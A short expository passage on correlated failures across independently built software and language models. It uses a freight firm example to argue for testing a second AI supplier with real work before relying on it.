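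Models from different companies can have similar faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each one on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance. Language models seem to have a similar problem. In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

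A second supplier protects well against an outage, a contract dispute or a fault in one company's model, but less well against a danger that all such models share. It also has to be ready before the removal begins. If the freight firm has a contract with a rival but has never sent it a real delivery schedule, the first day of the removal will also be the first test. Sending the rival a tenth of the work every week would cost more than using one supplier, but the firm would find faults while it could still return that work to the original supplier.
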